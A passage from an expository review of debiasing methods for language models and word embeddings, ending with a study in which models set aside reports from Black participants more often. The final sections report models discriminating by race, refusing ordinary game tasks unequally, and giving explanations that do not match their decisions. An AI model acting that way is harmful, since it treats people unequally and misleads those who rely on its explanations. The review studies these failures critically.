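Correcting each attribute separately gave the smaller average gap but left at least one group far from the rest. For nurses and surgeons, however, it did better on both measures. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) cites this study as evidence that correcting for groups separately tends not to work for combinations of them, but the study's results are more mixed.

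A correction can also be misdirected when one attribute is a proxy for another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of the gender pay gap, part of which is a penalty for motherhood. A remedy based only on gender can disadvantage men who care for children.

### Four methods, ten models and four kinds of bias

Reducing one bias can make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven families including Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Each run targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four.

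Two of the methods remove a direction from the model's activations. The researchers gave the model pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. If v is that direction, with a length of 1, and h is the list of numbers the model has calculated for a token, the correction is

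h′ = h − (h · v) v

The product h · v measures how far h extends along v, so h′ has no component along v. The method the study calls logit steering removes this component in the second-to-last layer, and activation patching removes it in each of the last five. The researchers took v from the last layer, so it may not represent gender or race as well in earlier layers.

The third method, BiasEdit, trains small helper networks to adjust the weights of the model's second-to-last layer. The adjustments continue until the model assigns equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, while keeping the model's other predictions much the same. The fourth method is a prompt containing examples of neutral statements and an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

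To measure the results, Chand and colleagues used StereoSet items in which a model compares three possible next sentences. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped one is "He doesn't speak English", the counter-stereotyped one is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated one is "Dogs have funny tails". The stereotype score S is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence to the counter-stereotyped one, so 50 means no preference. The coherence score is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of those two to the unrelated sentence. The main measure combines them:

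combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of the 160 runs (20.6%). Of the 480 measurements of biases that a run had not targeted, 151 (31.5%) became significantly worse.

These two figures don't show how often a gain on one dimension came with a loss on another, because the second includes runs that failed on their own target. With three untargeted dimensions per run, the 151 losses could come from as few as 51 runs or as many as 151. Chand and colleagues also describe a dense cluster of runs that reduced the targeted bias and increased others. But they place it in the bottom right of their chart, where runs with the opposite result would be, according to the axes.

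A lower combined score does not necessarily mean more bias. For example, a model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers coherence to 75 and the stereotype score to 55, the combined score falls to 67.5, even though the model prefers stereotypes less often. Debiasing runs that targeted professions lowered the combined score for professions by an average of 3.16 points. The researchers attribute this drop to damage to the models' general language ability.

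The stereotype score alone gives a clearer picture of each method's effect on its target.

| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell (of 40) |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 29 |
| Prompt | 18 |
| Activation patching | 17 |
| Logit steering | 14 |

A method that changed the scores at random would lower them in about half the runs, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. However, its helper networks were trained on StereoSet items, so part of its success may come from familiarity with the test. The prompt was at a disadvantage because seven of the ten models had not been trained to follow instructions.

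Relying on StereoSet limits the conclusions in other ways. The sentences about the Hispanic neighbour differ in much more than how stereotyped they are, and no item repeats them for a neighbour of another ethnicity. A model could prefer one sentence because it is more common, which is the weakness Stepanova and colleagues found in single-pair scores. StereoSet also reflects modern English-speaking cultures, and critics doubt that all its stereotypes are harmful.

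Religion scores showed both the largest improvements and the largest losses when runs targeted a different category. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in a way that overlaps with race and gender. But only 78 items concern religion, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points. They acknowledge that this could exaggerate the effects. Removing a random direction from the same models would show how much damage an arbitrary change causes.

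None of the runs measured a combination of identities. If an attempt to reduce gender bias makes a model more biased about religion, the added bias could affect Muslim women and Muslim men equally. The study is good evidence that researchers should check for biases other than the one they target, but it doesn't show how reducing one bias affects bias about combinations of identities.

### Removing warmth and competence

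Some researchers have looked for a correction that covers many groups at once, based on the stereotype content model. This theory in social psychology holds that people judge groups mainly by warmth (how friendly they seem) and competence (how capable they seem). Omrani and colleagues, a different team from Omrani Sabbaghi's, proposed removing the warmth and competence directions from word embeddings, so that developers would not need a separate direction for every group.

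Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, extended this to combinations of race and gender. They used Word2Vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch, three older collections with one fixed embedding per word. To find a direction for warmth, they subtracted one embedding from the other in 15 pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "fake", and took the main direction of the differences. They did the same for competence.

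They represented a combined identity by either adding the embeddings of a race word and a gender word or joining them end to end. For example, adding [1, 2] and [3, 4] gives [4, 6], while joining them gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. They applied three corrections to the resulting combinations, of which there were more than 1,600. The simplest correction subtracts the bias direction from every embedding. Linear projection removes the part of an embedding that lies along that direction, like the formula for h′ above, and partial projection is a more conservative version.

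The table averages the results over the three corrections. Coherence is the correlation between each group's similarities to words about warmth and competence before the correction and those same similarities after it. The last three columns give the share of analogies the corrected embeddings completed as expected.

| Embeddings | Coherence: race | Coherence: gender | Coherence: combined | Analogies: race | Analogies: gender | Analogies: combined |
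|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| GloVe | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 19% | 24% | 11% |
| ConceptNet | 0.920 | 0.883 | 0.998 | 13% | 11% | 13% |

Adding and joining gave similar results. Kocadag and colleagues conclude that the method also works well for combined identities but somewhat reduces performance on analogies. The size of that reduction is uncertain because they compare corrected combinations with corrected single words, and the sum of two words might perform poorly on analogies even before correction.

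Neither measure shows how much bias remains. High coherence may even be a bad sign. If a correction had removed the differences in warmth between groups, their similarities to words such as "friendly" should have changed order, but for combined identities the order hardly changed. Subtraction cannot remove such differences at all. If a and b are the embeddings of two groups and v is the bias direction, then

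(a − v) − (b − v) = a − b

so the groups differ by exactly as much as before.

The combined embeddings also cannot contain an interaction between the two words. With linear projection, correcting the sum of two word embeddings gives the same result as correcting each one and then adding them. Concatenating the embeddings only places them side by side. If people use "Black woman" in a way that neither word predicts, these embeddings lack that association, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would remove it.

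Projection can also hide a bias without removing it. As Kocadag and colleagues note, Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar stereotypes still cluster together after such corrections, because the bias does not lie along a single direction.

### Steering a model while it answers

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a direction to a chat model's activations rather than removing one, and does so only when a detector finds signs of bias. Li, Fan and colleagues tested the method on six Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

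The detector is a simple classifier that reads the activations in one middle layer just before the model answers. Li and colleagues trained it mainly on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark in which the right answer is often that there is not enough information. To compute the steering vector, they took 110 BBQ questions, each with a stereotyped answer and an answer of "unknown", and averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers. When the detector classifies an answer as more likely biased than not, the program adds this vector to the model's activations.

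The table shows results for three of the models with and without steering. UNQOVER is another set of questions that lack the information needed to answer them. The CrowS-Pairs figure is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped version, so 50 is neutral.

| Model | BBQ, correct | UNQOVER, correct | CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
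| Llama 2 13B | 49% → 74% | 34% → 53% | 70.9 → 69.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% → 90% | 21% → 58% | 67.8 → 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% → 73% | 33% → 54% | 71.5 → 71.1 |

After steering, the models answered far more questions correctly, and their scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. But the CrowS-Pairs score fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points across all six models. The models still assigned higher probability to the stereotyped sentences, so steering seems to have changed their answers but left most of the associations in place.

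The vector may mainly encode the answer "not enough information", which separates the two answers in every pair. Vectors that Li and colleagues built from different categories, such as age or religion, were nearly the same, with cosine similarities above 0.90. When they added the vector to every question without the detector, three of the six models became less accurate on BBQ. That would happen if the vector made models say "unknown" even when the text contained the answer.

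FairSteer has had limited testing on combinations of identities, through BBQ's questions about race with gender and race with social class. Li and colleagues report that it improved Llama 2 13B's accuracy in every category, including these two. But they used questions from the same categories to train the detector and build the vector, and they didn't compare the results with those of separate corrections for race and gender. A detector trained on one category was over 90% accurate on that category but below 80% on the others, so it might miss bias against combinations it wasn't trained on.

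### Swapping identity words in training text

Developers can also change a model's training data. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with its identity words swapped, so that "She is a nurse" also appears as "He is a nurse". Swapping every gender word makes "nurse" appear equally often with male and female words.

Unlike closing the average gaps, swapping identity words can remove an interaction from the text, but swapping only gender words can spread a stereotype to another group. Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about each of four groups, and "angry" appears in 20 of those about Black women and 5 of those about each other group. After copies with the gender swapped are added, Black women and Black men each have 200 sentences, 25 of which contain "angry". The share falls from 20% to 12.5% for Black women but rises from 5% to 12.5% for Black men, so the stereotype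 now covers Black people of both genders. Swapping race words as well, in every combination, would give all four groups 8.75%.

Swapping identity terms is harder in real text. First names and indirect cues may keep their associations, some swaps produce false sentences about pregnancy or prostates, and "non-binary" has no obvious counterpart. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, addressed part of this problem by training a model on human-written rewrites. The model changed the identities in a text better than fixed rules did.

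In *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (2022), Lalor, Yang and colleagues ran the main early test of such methods on combinations of attributes. They applied swapping and three other methods to BERT, RoBERTa or GloVe, then trained classifiers for ten tasks, such as judging from people's writing how anxious they were or how well they understood health information. The data covered up to five attributes: gender, race, age, education and income.

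Lalor and colleagues measured disparate impact, the rate of positive predictions for a disadvantaged group divided by the rate for a privileged one, and adjusted it for real differences between the groups. Debiasing mostly preserved accuracy but reduced the disparities only slightly. The disparities for gender alone were 5% to 10% or less on most tasks, and those for combinations of identities were often 20% to 50% higher.

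That does not show that these methods fail on interactions. The methods targeted gender, so there was no reason to expect them to remove disparities by age or income. Lalor and colleagues also compared opposite groups, such as older women with younger men, so the separate effects of age and gender could add up to a larger disparity without any interaction between them.

### Telling a model not to stereotype

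Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and Le Jeune and colleagues compared two of them in StereoTales, their study of identity pairings in stories. They ran 3,555 prompts on all 23 models with no extra instruction, with a request to focus on "fairness and objectivity", and with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The main text describes the fairness request as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but its wording doesn't mention diversity, so the experiment didn't test the effect of asking for diversity.

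| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Do not use stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. Forbidding stereotypes significantly reduced the total number of associations, but the drop in harmful ones was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.12 compared with no instruction). Harmful associations fell by 14% and all associations by 17%, so the instruction did not reduce harmful associations more than associations overall.

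Even a clear drop would not prove that the models had lost the associations, since they would write the same stories as before if the instruction were removed. A model can also avoid a stereotype by leaving out a character's religion or income, which leaves fewer links for the researchers to find. Counting how often each attribute was "unknown" under each instruction would show whether this happened.

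### When models disregard what a Black participant reports

Avoiding identity can be harmful when a model also discards information that someone has provided. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured this using a game with two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip and judges which urn it came from. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and must estimate the participant's reliability.

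If 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, and 30% of those in the blue urn, a red report from someone who is right 80% of the time has these probabilities:

with the red urn: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

with the blue urn: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The report therefore multiplies the odds of the red urn over the blue one by about 1.6. If the model sets the reliability at 0.5, both probabilities become 0.5 and the report doesn't change the odds. Models often chose exactly 0.5 and almost never a value just above it, so Arnold and colleagues treat choosing 0.5 as a separate decision to ignore the report.

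They described the participant in 22 ways, such as "a Black participant" or "another participant, who is left-handed", and ran 6,600 games on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The widest racial gap came from GPT-5.6 Luna when it reasoned at length before answering.

| Participant | Reports set aside | Average reliability in the other games | Average reliability in all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 46% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
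| White | 9% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

When Luna did assess Black participants, it trusted them slightly more than white participants. An audit that excluded games with a value of 0.5 would therefore show a small preference for Black participants, even though Luna used their reports less overall.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside. When GPT-5.6 Terra reasoned briefly, it set reports aside more often for white participants (47%) than for Black participants (35%). Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 66% of games with a Black participant and 41% of games with a white participant.

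Race also seemed to matter more for children. Arnold and colleagues report that a model set aside 77% of reports from a Black schoolboy and 17% from a white one. Luna set aside 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% from a white one. If the boys' figures also come from Luna, the racial gap was 43 percentage points wider for boys. With 30 games per description, this difference is about three standard errors when measured in percentage points but only 1.6 when measured in log-odds, so the evidence for an interaction depends on the scale.

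### Rules about words

Developers train assistants not to judge people by race or gender. Arnold and colleagues argue that models have learned to apply this rule to particular words rather than to the groups those words describe. When Luna set aside a report from "a Black participant", 65% of its explanations named race as a protected identity. In Spanish, 70% did so for "afrodescendiente" but none did for "negro", the ordinary translation of "Black".

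These figures describe the models' explanations, which are an unreliable guide to their decisions. Luna set aside 67% of reports from "an Indigenous participant", a higher share than for any other single word for race or nationality, yet only 3% of its explanations mentioned that identity. Models also gave the same explanation for very different reliability estimates. The evidence that models react to words is clearer in their explanations than in their decisions.

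The study also tested only finished assistants, so it cannot show that the training against bias caused the problem. Running the game on both a pretrained model and the assistant made from it would test this more directly.

Instructions made the problem worse. When Luna reasoned briefly, a warning that reports "are not always accurate" raised the share it set aside from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When Arnold and colleagues told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside 63% to 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. This second instruction made its treatment of the groups more equal, but mainly because it set aside most reports from all of them.

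Feedback worked better: in twelve-round games, the researchers scored each reliability estimate and then showed the model whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, trust in Black and white participants with identical records differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five model settings tested. Scoring the estimates without showing whether the reports were true had led Luna to disregard almost every report for all twelve rounds.

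The feedback gave the models evidence about each participant, so they needed to rely less on the description. It did not change the models, and a new conversation would begin without it. Many real decisions also provide no such feedback. For example, an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.
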